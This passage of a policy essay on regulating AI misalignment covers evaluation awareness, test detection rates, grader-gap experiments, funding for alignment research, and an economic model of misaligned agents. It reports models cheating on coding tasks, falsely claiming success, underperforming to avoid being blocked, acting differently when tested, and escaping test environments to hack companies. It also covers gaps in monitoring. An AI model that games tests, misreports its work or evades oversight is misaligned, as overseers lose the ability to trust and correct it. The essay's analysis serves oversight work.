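| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Chance to underperform so as to avoid being blocked from release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
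| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |

The researchers said they could not yet tell what produced the first result, which looks like a major success. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this awareness inside six models whose internal workings are open to outsiders. They used pairs of prompts to build a simple detector that tries to tell test questions from ordinary conversation using a model's internal activity. Its best score exceeded 0.7 for every model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested. A regulator who counted only stated suspicions could miss most cases of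 this awareness.

But the detector was far from perfect, and test questions differ from everyday chat in subject and style as well as purpose. The detector also can't show that a model acts on the difference. Anthropic tested this more directly by suppressing patterns linked to test awareness inside Opus 4.6. Suppressing one of them moderately increased misbehaviour in automated audits, to a rate above that of an unaltered Opus 4.5 but below that of Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing the others had much smaller effects. Anthropic suggests an innocent explanation, that wondering about a test may be part of how the model spots people trying to misuse it. Either way, the audits probably made Opus 4.6 look somewhat better than it was, though the size of the effect suggests they were still informative.

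The problem persists in newer models. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, that model did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but talked about being tested significantly more than earlier models had. Some of the improvement may therefore be a response to being tested.

Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to deliver a verdict on an Anthropic model because the model's output so often mentioned that it was being tested. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research. If the law had required a pass before release, someone would have had to decide whether no verdict counted as a failure. Developers would object to a release being blocked because an evaluator was unsure, but allowing it would favor models that are hard to evaluate. A standard could at least require evaluators to report a model's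 awareness of being tested alongside its score. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), published in September, is a benchmark for measuring that awareness.

### What a pass is worth

A regulator would also have to set a pass mark. A mark of zero misbehaviour would have kept some widely used models off the market. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) quotes developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. A mark that passed both would soon look too lenient. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

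A model that misbehaves less often can still be more dangerous. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. A more capable model can do more damage when it does misbehave, so the pass mark would have to account for severity as well as frequency.

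Whatever pass mark the regulator sets, the value of a pass depends on what share of misaligned models the test catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of models are misaligned and that the test wrongly fails 5% of the aligned ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 models when the test catches 80% of the misaligned ones, and when evaluation awareness has cut that figure to 20%.

| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 20% |
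|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models that fail | 80 | 20 |
| Misaligned models that pass | 20 | 80 |
| Aligned models that fail | 45 | 45 |
| Aligned models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model that passed is misaligned | 20 of 875, or 2.3% | 80 of 935, or 8.6% |
| Chance that a model that failed is misaligned | 80 of 125, or 64% | 20 of 65, or 31% |

If *p* is the share of models that are misaligned, *d* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the share of aligned models it wrongly flags, the chance that a model that passes is misaligned is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

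Passing the better test cuts the estimated risk from 10% to 2.3%, while passing the weaker one barely changes it, yet the developer would receive the same certificate. Failing even the weaker test triples the estimated risk. So a test can be too weak to clear a model for release but still good enough to justify a closer look at the models that fail. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger when a rule would treat a pass as proof of safety than when it would require developers to investigate a failure.

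Adding tests helps only if they fail in different ways. If a model passed two independent tests that each caught 80% of misaligned models, the estimate would fall to about 0.5%. But if the same 20 misaligned models recognised both tests, the second would catch none of them, and the estimate would stay above 2%. Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that researchers can't measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced system directly, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and readings of internal activity. They warn that these substitutes often share assumptions, and that anyone who treats them as independent can reach a confident conclusion that is badly wrong.

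In practice, nobody knows the detection rate, because measuring it would require models already known to be misaligned. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 makes its case in stages, covering what to expect of the model before testing, what the alignment assessment found, and whether the model could have undermined that assessment. These correspond roughly to the 10%, the test result and the detection rate in the example. A regulator could examine each part of such an argument, although that would take more expertise than checking a score.

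### Inferring behaviour elsewhere

Even an accurate record of what a model did in a test may be a poor guide to what it will do afterwards. A model may behave honestly because it has learned to be honest or because it believes the grader rewards honesty, and the two look the same until the grader is gone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, presents a way to tell them apart.

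Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and papers. One copy read that graders reward a certain style of code while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. If both copies wrote code in whichever style their grader supposedly liked, the model was following the grader. They call the difference between the copies the grader gap.

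In versions of o3 saved before safety training, the gap tended to grow as training went on. The team then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, a model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. Whether the model kept its promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded in the later version than in the earlier one.

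To check the method, the researchers tried it on models with known flaws. A model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had a gap of 86 points on one measure, compared with 33 for the unmodified original. The researchers also trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. Experiments like these could help a regulator estimate a detection rate. But a flaw that researchers have planted may be easier to find than one that arose on its own. To use the method, an inspector would also need permission to retrain copies of a company's model.

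Großmann objects more generally, citing mathematical results showing that a finite number of observations generally can't certify how a system will behave across unlimited situations. He acknowledges that these are worst-case results, and they don't rule out narrow guarantees. Regulators accept medical trials even though those are also finite.

Tests can also miss misbehaviour because it is rare. A model that does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks has about a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 test runs without doing it. If it handled a million tasks a day, it would misbehave this way about ten times a day. A model might also choose to misbehave rarely enough to avoid detection. Anthropic tried to test whether Opus 4.6 could do that, but decided the model had not shown its full ability and placed little confidence in the result.

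### What an inspector can check now

Some useful facts can be established without measuring a model's aims. In May 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Google's Gemini reached the internet and hacked into three companies. Google confirmed this only in September, after an investigation by the Wall Street Journal, as Schoon (2026) reports in *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago*. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes the escape to a testing partner's misconfiguration. Gemini may have been misaligned, or it may have been carrying out its assigned exercise in the wrong place. An inspector wouldn't need to settle that question to establish which systems Gemini entered and when Google found out.

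Incidents can also change an expert judgement that tests had not changed. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Investigators would need to know what the developer had authorised before each run. Großmann points out that if people define a system's intended behaviour only after something goes wrong, they can call almost any harm unintended. Investigators could compare the logs with a dated record of permitted tools, networks and targets.

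Those logs could also show whether a monitoring system was running, whether it raised an alert, and whether anyone stopped the run. Training records could show whether a penalty had affected the model's reasoning, as it did at Google, or whether the developer had trained on cases resembling the test. They would also show which version the developer tested. Anthropic, for example, looked for hidden messages in the reasoning of a nearly final version of Opus 4.6, though it expected similar results from the released one. The logs and records would help an inspector decide how far to trust a model's score, though they would not prove the model aligned.

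Incident records contain only what somebody noticed, so a careless company could have the fewest incidents on record. A working monitor may also miss violations, and Großmann cites recent audits that found gaps in monitoring systems and ways to get around them. An inspector could test for this by staging a harmless violation to see whether the monitor raised an alert and how long staff took to stop the run.

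## Public funding of alignment research as the alternative

The case for waiting to regulate misalignment depends on somebody doing the research first. Its supporters would give much of that work to scientists in universities, nonprofits and public institutes. Governments and charities would fund it and choose the questions, the scientists would look for better tests and remedies, and officials would use the results to write rules that work. Several such programmes now exist, so there is some evidence of how much money they have, what their researchers can study and how quickly they get started.

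### Why companies might do too little

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and its producer can't easily keep people from using it. Koonin argues that interpretability findings are public goods. Their benefits are spread so widely that no company can capture enough of them to justify the cost, so the market undersupplies the research, and he recommends funding it with public money. He also expects the opacity of today's models to be temporary.

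Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method for reading a model's aims would cost $50 million to develop and would be worth $20 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $100 million, twice the cost. But a developer that paid the full cost itself would lose $30 million, so each would rather wait for a rival to do it. A government could pay for the method and publish it, and the developers' gains would exceed the cost even without counting the benefit to the public.

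The real market is less bleak than this. Developers pay for interpretability, partly because understanding a model helps them improve it, and they can keep some of what they learn private. Koonin does not estimate the shortfall.

A public grant may pay for work that a company would have done anyway. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that alignment research also makes AI more useful. A chatbot that does what its developer intends is safer, but it also sells better. They advise public funders to favour projects that most reduce the risk of accidents and misuse relative to how much they add to a product's usefulness. By that standard, research on detecting deceptive models would usually be a better use of public money than research on making assistants more helpful.

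They also describe a "dangerous valley". Research might make a system safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it, but still too dangerous for everyone else, because the developer bears only part of any harm. One of their remedies is a licensing regime in which regulators can block a release. The public-good argument doesn't address this problem, because a subsidy can give companies a better method free but no reason to use it when doing so would delay a profitable product.

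### Britain's programmes

In the UK government's 2025 announcement of the Alignment Project's launch, Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*. About one in thirteen succeeded. The winners' fields include mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science.

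The AI Security Institute's page *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and the average works out at about £450,000. Researchers can also receive cloud computing, credits for using companies' models online, and advice from the institute's scientists. At the launch, the technology news site DIGIT reported that up to £5 million in cloud credits would be available.

AI companies supplied part of the money. The UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, puts OpenAI's share at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic also contributed. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the company gave the money because no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and some ideas are better pursued outside the leading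 companies. That motive is reasonable, but scientists who hope for a second grant may hesitate to embarrass a donor. The advisory board offers some protection, since five of its seven members are academics. The other two work at Redwood Research and Google DeepMind.

The same press release announced a second round for the summer of 2026. Applications are now closed, and the institute considers a similar programme unlikely this year, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A laboratory can't hire people for a five-year project when funding is this uncertain.

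The institute is better placed than its grantees to influence policy. It is part of the government and has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to the leading models, so its scientists can test a model and brief ministers themselves. Grantees at universities have to publish their findings or persuade the institute to pass them on.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs the Alignment Project, also runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, and on how organisations might use such tools. A proof could suit a regulator better than a test score because it would hold whether or not the model recognised that it was being tested. But it would cover only properties that had been precisely specified, and nobody has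 yet precisely specified what it means for a model to do what its developer intended.

### America's programme

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Control means keeping an AI system within limits people have set, and adversarial robustness is resistance to deliberate attack. The plan chose DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead the programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. In the resulting programme, AI Forge, university teams are to work on problems government and industry have chosen.

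*AI Forge* (2026), the DARPA report that sets out those problems, draws on a January workshop with eight frontier developers and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's reasoning resembles Koonin's. The agency says the problems are "underfunded and under-explored" because they offer companies no immediate commercial payoff.

Although the DARPA programme is about national security, much of it concerns misalignment. It covers how to contain an agent whose learned goals may differ from its operator's, and how to build tests that predict an agent's later behaviour when the agent may realise it is being tested. A regulator would need such tests. But the military purpose influences the research questions. DARPA wants containment that does not reduce "mission effectiveness", whereas a civilian regulator might accept a slower system if it were safer.

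*DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026) reports that projects are to receive between $750,000 and $3 million each. Interest is strong, with nearly 130 responses to a request for information, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* web page. But the programme has moved slowly. NSF announced a summer 2026 launch, with a nonprofit running the programme. GovSignals, which hosts the application portal, then listed a second set of research questions, including how to control AI systems that carry out research and development on their own. It promised a new schedule for 23 October. Fifteen months after the Action Plan, universities were still applying for access to the portal that lists the funding opportunities.

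### Charitable money

Charities have moved much faster. The largest funder described here is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

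Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Irving, the former chief scientist of Britain's institute. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution may therefore receive more than four times as much as all the projects in Britain's fund combined.

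Coefficient confirmed a grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. It approved another grant, $10 million towards an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. A public agency would struggle to copy this. Public grants are slow partly because the agency has to give every applicant a fair chance and account for the money afterwards. Making grants quickly also requires a great deal of trust in a few people's judgement.

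Smaller sums come from elsewhere. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces funding from several backers for a single nonprofit laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing a little over $5 million, including Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch scheming agents. The forum is an industry body, and its fund also pays for work on biological and cyber risks.

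Much more philanthropic money may follow. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers giving to all causes and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares. Anthropic did so on 19 November, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the companies' own valuations. A fall in share prices could shrink the budgets of the people checking the models. Donors who still held shares could also lose money if a grantee's findings kept a product off the market.

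### How the sums compare

At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift, which was worth $7.5 million or £5.6 million, Britain's fund comes to about $36 million.

| Source of money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million (about $36 million) | Alignment research, partly with company money |
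| AI Forge | $750,000 to $3 million per project | Interpretability, control, robustness and, since the second cycle, assurance |
| Backers of FAR.AI | Over $30 million | One laboratory |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $5 million | 11 grants, some on biological and cyber risks |

Adding these figures would not give a reliable total. Coefficient counts commitments, some of which grantees will spend over several years, and its total includes security and training as well as alignment research. The same dollar could appear twice if one funder gives through another. The table also omits ARIA, many smaller donors and everything the companies spend on their own staff. The total for alignment research alone could be well below Coefficient's billion or somewhat above it.

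Spending on AI itself is far larger. Anthropic's share offering raised about $81 billion in a day, the Associated Press reported, around 80 times what Coefficient, the largest charitable funder, expects to commit this year. The ratio is only a rough guide, because a share offering is not an annual development budget and some of the proceeds will presumably pay for safety work. But even if the ratio were five times too high, the difference would still be 16-fold.

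Governments also spend far more on using AI than on aligning it. In October 2026 the White House announced more than $6 billion for science, including $2.4 billion for the Genesis Mission Consortium, part of a federal drive to speed up research with AI (Edwards, 2026, *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*). AI Forge would have to fund 800 projects at its maximum grant to match the consortium's share. Three months earlier the government had pledged $5 billion for AI in federally backed science, though this may overlap with the October sum. That same week, the White House's senior science adviser told lawmakers that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). New alignment grants would have to compete for money from that smaller budget.

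### What outside researchers can study

Funding alone does not give researchers access to the internals of a company's model. The Alignment Project's credits let researchers send a model questions and read its answers, which is enough for many honeypot tests but not for examining the model's internal activity or retraining a copy. The experiments that measured how closely versions of o3 followed their grader required retraining, and they were possible because OpenAI took part.

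DARPA promises university teams access to advanced models and to computing power on the scale that frontier developers use. If the companies deliver this, it will be a real improvement. Yet one of DARPA's research problems is how to trace a failure to its cause "without access to model internals", so the agency evidently expects some investigators to lack that access.

Researchers can study open-weight models without asking permission, since anyone can download and examine them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for such work. These models are useful for developing methods, but a method that works on them may fail on a more capable model that only its developer can examine. Even the best-funded nonprofit could not train a comparable model from scratch. Resolution, with up to $160 million, plans no large training runs.

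Companies sometimes invite outsiders to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and Coefficient has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. The grant keeps skilled investigators available, but they needed OpenAI's invitation to take part in that investigation. A grant doesn't give its holder the power to demand a company's logs, or to stop a release if the logs are alarming.

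### Findings that are hard to check

More public funding would produce more alignment papers, but a funder may find it hard to tell which are right. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can readily agree whether an answer is correct, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. Researchers who want to make a model more capable can train it, run a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. Alignment researchers have no equally safe way to check their answers, because the real test would be to release a model and see whether it does serious harm.

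Other sciences have recovered from bad judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon it. In alignment, however, an overly optimistic finding could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anybody discovered the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues add that at any given moment most alignment research might be wrong, and researchers might be unable to tell.

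Funders hope that AI will speed up alignment research, but using it could also make the research harder to check. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so the errors that remain in their research will tend to be ones that human reviewers miss. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a hundred studies written by them could provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

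Irving co-authored that paper, yet Resolution plans to automate part of its work. It is betting on mathematical theory, where it sees more ways to check an answer than in experiments aimed at a better score. That seems a sensible response, though a correct theorem about a simplified model may reveal little about a real one. Funders could also pay separate teams to repeat important experiments and look for errors. Otherwise, publicly funded research could give lawmakers a flawed test that looks sound, which might lead them to relax other precautions.

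### Grants with duties attached

Research funding has sometimes carried binding duties. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and some feared accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger.

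The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, turned that principle into conditions for its grants. Its *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules*, issued in June 1976, set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and prohibited some experiments. Institutions had to set up committees to oversee the work, and those that broke the rules could lose their funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval, and the NIH took away some of his grants.

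The agency did this without a new statute or proof that recombinant DNA had harmed anyone. As researchers gained experience and the danger began to seem smaller, it relaxed the rules. A funder can evidently impose duties while the science is unsettled and revise them later.

But the guidelines did not bind companies that paid for their own research. Bills to extend them to private laboratories failed in Congress in the late 1970s. Many companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory for everyone working within its limits.

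That gap would be far wider in AI. In 1976 many of the scientists doing the risky experiments depended on public grants. Today private companies train the most capable models with private money, and alignment grants go mostly to people studying the danger, so safety conditions on those grants would do little to constrain the companies. A government would have more leverage if it attached conditions to something developers want, such as the federal contracts Tillipman discusses. It could also require companies that help choose AI Forge's research problems to give the scientists working on those problems access to their models.

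### Whether the work has really been divided

Leaving misalignment to researchers rather than regulators is a division of labour only if funding is proportionate to the risk, researchers have access to the systems, and there is a process for acting on their findings. Grants alone can't create that process, because it depends on what governments and companies have agreed to do when research finds a problem. There is already evidence on which to judge the funding and the access.

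Nobody knows how large the risk is, so it is difficult to tell whether spending is proportionate to it. A 1% annual chance of a trillion-dollar loss is an expected loss of $10 billion a year, about ten times Coefficient's commitments for 2026. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected loss is $100 million a year, and someone who accepted that figure might think the foundation was overspending. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to extinction forecasts apply to both guesses. The right budget also depends on how much of the risk research could remove, which is no easier to estimate.

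The evidence is mixed on whether good work goes undone for lack of money. Britain's fund rejected more than nine in ten applicants, though some surely deserved it. But Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its growth and that it sees more promising projects than people to work on them. Charities therefore now seem to be short of people as much as money, which weakens the claim that the world is simply neglecting the problem.

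It gives less support to the claim that governments have allocated money sensibly. Sunak described loss of control as something leaders should take seriously, and the Action Plan named interpretability and control as priorities. Yet Britain's fund relied on AI companies for part of a modest budget and has not held a second round, and the American programme took more than a year to get organised. A private foundation has provided most of the funding. No government gave it that responsibility, and it can stop without consulting voters. Judged by their own statements, governments have not met the funding condition, although charities have made up part of the shortfall.

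None of this proves that deepfakes or biased hiring software crowded out misalignment. Officials may have been slow, or unable to find enough experts. But a government that cites research as its reason for not regulating should at least be able to point to a programme that does that research.

Larger grants would not end researchers' dependence on developers for access to advanced models. Some researchers, especially at Britain's institute, do study these models closely, but only with the developers' cooperation. A company can withdraw access, limit it to querying the model, or grant it only to people it trusts. Even if Coefficient doubled Resolution's budget, Resolution would still need a developer's consent to look inside that developer's model.

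## Leaving misalignment to the companies that build the models

One argument for leaving misalignment to developers is that outside researchers need a developer's consent to look inside its best models. The developer's own staff can read a model's internal activity, retrain a copy, compare versions saved at different stages, and change the next training run when they find a fault. They could also start correcting deceptive behaviour the same day they learned of it, whereas a regulator would have to order the company to correct it.

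Supporters of this arrangement also argue that developers already want to solve the problem, because customers won't pay for a system that does something other than what they asked. If that motive is strong enough, a binding rule would add little besides paperwork.

### The commercial case for alignment

*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, an essay from AE Studio, which does alignment research, relies mainly on the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it to make models less harmful. According to the essay, almost every leading developer adopted it, mainly because it also made models better at conversation and other tasks. Even a company that cared nothing about alignment would have had to use it to keep up.

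The essay lists ten studies in which work that could count as safety research also improved performance. In one, researchers trained models to criticise wrong solutions to problems instead of imitating right ones. After about an hour of training on about 50,000 examples, the models matched others trained on far more data.

An essay by AE Studio compares alignment to solar power, which cost $100 a watt in the 1970s and now costs less than 30 cents. People who don't care about the climate buy it because it is cheap. But the essay partly credits public policy for cheap clean energy, so the comparison doesn't fully support leaving alignment to the market. AE Studio wants the government to offer grants, computing credits or preferential contracts to firms that use the best alignment methods. A commenter asked whether officials could tell alignment work from ordinary product development relabelled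 as safety.

The commercial motive works best on faults that customers can see. Customers will notice an assistant that books the wrong flight, but they are less likely to notice one that has learned to sound right when it is wrong, and may even prefer it. Human feedback can encourage this, as in the experiment where it made AI systems more convincing but no more correct. None of the essay's ten studies deals with a model that hides what it is doing. AE Studio itself considers such methods very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems, and warns that more capable models may find more ways around oversight.

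### Harm to people who aren't customers

A misaligned system can also hurt people who never bought it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that Hugging Face was not part of. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and a firm that ignores such harm will spend too little on preventing it.

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year. It prevents $4 million of expected losses to the developer and its customers, and $30 million to everyone else. Society would gain a net $24 million, but the developer would lose $6 million. Lawsuits and bad publicity can make the developer bear some of the outsiders' losses, but only if someone traces the harm to its source.

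Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that delays a release to correct a fault may lose business to one that doesn't. In an open letter quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". More recently, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter describing every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure", as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, both endorsed the second letter, which makes it hard to argue that self-interest alone will make companies careful.

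### A model of misaligned agents at work

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) works out how far markets can restrain a misaligned AI. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the views in the paper are his own.

He imagines an economy of many identical firms, each with a fixed amount of AI capacity, *A*. An AI agent controls the capacity. It puts some into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to a task the owner doesn't want, such as getting code to pass a test without making the code work. The owner knows what the agent's objective is but can't enforce how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses *b* to maximise

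*m*·Π(*A* − *b*) + *ψ*·log(1 + *b*/*b*₀).

The first part is profit. Π(*A* − *b*) is what the firm earns from the capacity left for useful work, and *m* is the share of profit that the agent expects to survive a "common loss", a disaster that hits all firms at once. The second part is the agent's score on the unwanted task. The weight on that score is *ψ*, and *b*₀ determines how quickly extra diversion stops adding to it.

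If the agent diverts slightly more capacity, the first part falls at the rate *m*·Π′, where Π′ is the profit from one more unit of useful capacity. The second part rises at the rate *ψ*/(*b*₀ + *b*), which is the derivative of the logarithmic term. The agent keeps diverting while the gain exceeds the loss, and stops where they are equal:

*m*·Π′ = *ψ*/(*b*₀ + *b*), which gives *b* = *ψ*/(*m*·Π′) − *b*₀.

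If this formula gives zero or a negative number, the agent diverts nothing.

In a firm with *A* = 1, *b*₀ = 0.1 and Π′ fixed at 1, an agent with *ψ* = 0.3 diverts 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 of the firm's capacity when it expects all profit to survive (*m* = 1). If it expects only half to survive (*m* = 0.5), it diverts 0.3/0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5. The expected disaster reduces the reward for useful work but not the reward for a high test score, so pursuing the score becomes relatively more attractive. If the disaster cut both rewards by the same proportion, *m* would cancel out and the agent would still divert 0.2.

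An agent with *ψ* = 0.1 is also misaligned, but it diverts nothing when *m* = 1, so its owner would see a good product. When *m* falls to 0.5, the same agent starts diverting 0.1. In this model, customer satisfaction therefore doesn't prove that a system is aligned.

### How prices push back

In a real economy, Π′ would change as agents diverted more. Firms with less useful AI want fewer workers, and Pinter assumes a fixed number of available workers, so wages fall. With useful AI scarcer and labour cheaper, each remaining unit of useful AI earns more. If Π′ rose to 1.5, the agent that had diverted 0.5 would divert only 0.3.

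Pinter calls this effect price discipline. It does not require anyone to detect misalignment, which is attractive when tests are unreliable. But it only limits the damage, and the diversion still reduces output, workers' wages and owners' profits. It also works only if the agent cares somewhat about profit.

The risk of a shared loss weakens price discipline. Pinter assumes that the probability of a disaster rises with the total capacity that agents divert across the economy. An agent that expects widespread diversion therefore expects less profit to remain and diverts more itself, which helps make the expectation come true. In one of his examples, the same economy can settle with agents diverting about 3% of capacity or about 87%. That example assumes a disaster that leaves people with only 1% of their income, so it illustrates a possibility rather than forecasting an outcome.

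### Too much capacity, and sometimes too much checking

Owners in the model decide how much AI capacity to install by comparing its cost with the profit it will bring. Each takes wages and the risk of disaster as given, since one firm's purchase hardly affects either. But when all firms expand together, wages rise, useful work becomes less profitable at the margin, and agents divert more of the new capacity. This makes a disaster more likely, which encourages agents to divert still more and puts everyone's income at risk.

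Private owners can therefore invest too much even when they all calculate correctly. In Pinter's numerical example, firms install a capacity of 1, but people would be best off with about 0.86. At a capacity of 1, adding a little more costs 0.200 per unit but benefits society by only 0.141 per unit.

This doesn't justify a general tax on AI, because the result can reverse when Pinter adds a second industry. If makers of consumer devices install more AI and produce more devices, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, so agents in software firms return some capacity to useful work. Total diversion can then fall, in which case device makers may be investing too little. In his example, a small charge on AI capacity makes people better off or worse off depending on which industry it applies to.

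Owners can also buy verification, which lowers *ψ* in the model. Hidden tests, for example, make it harder for an agent to get credit for fake success. Pinter finds that more verification does not always help when capacity stays the same. If every firm verifies more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the improvement. Without any common risk, people would gain from a small coordinated cut in verification.

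Moving a little money from capacity to verification makes people better off. Better control makes up for the smaller stock of AI, so useful output hardly changes while diversion and risk fall. This result supports asking firms to spend a larger share of their AI budgets on control more than it supports simply demanding that they spend more.

To roughly estimate the size of these effects, Pinter asked four AI models for three assessments each of a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central answers implied that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss. The feedback from common risk added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

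These figures are weak evidence that the problem is small. Pinter acknowledges that low diversion was largely an assumption the AI models made, and he calls the exercise exploratory. Two of the 36 scenarios they supplied implied common-loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. It would also be odd to rely on AI systems to estimate how often AI systems misbehave. The theoretical results don't depend on the survey.

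The firms in Pinter's model use AI but don't build it. He holds the agents' objectives fixed and leaves to later research what would happen if firms could switch to a provider whose agents diverted less. The commercial case for alignment depends on such switching. His model therefore shows why the profits of AI's users may not restrain it enough, but leaves open whether competition among developers would do better. The developers' own record is more informative on that question.

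### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Such a promise moves resources from capability to control, a shift that Pinter's result on verification would support.

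The team lasted less than a year. According to Gizmodo, it dissolved when Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power. Citing people familiar with the team, Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never come close to providing 20%.

OpenAI could have kept this promise with a small share of its later computing power, because the 20% applied to what it had in mid-2023. If the total then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total. Outsiders had no published accounts to check the pledge against, and no authority could enforce it.

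OpenAI has since disbanded its AGI Readiness team, in October 2024, and its Mission Alignment team, in February 2026 after 16 months. The technology news site TNW calls the Mission Alignment team Superalignment's successor. But Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting the company's stated mission, so its closure may have had little effect on technical research.

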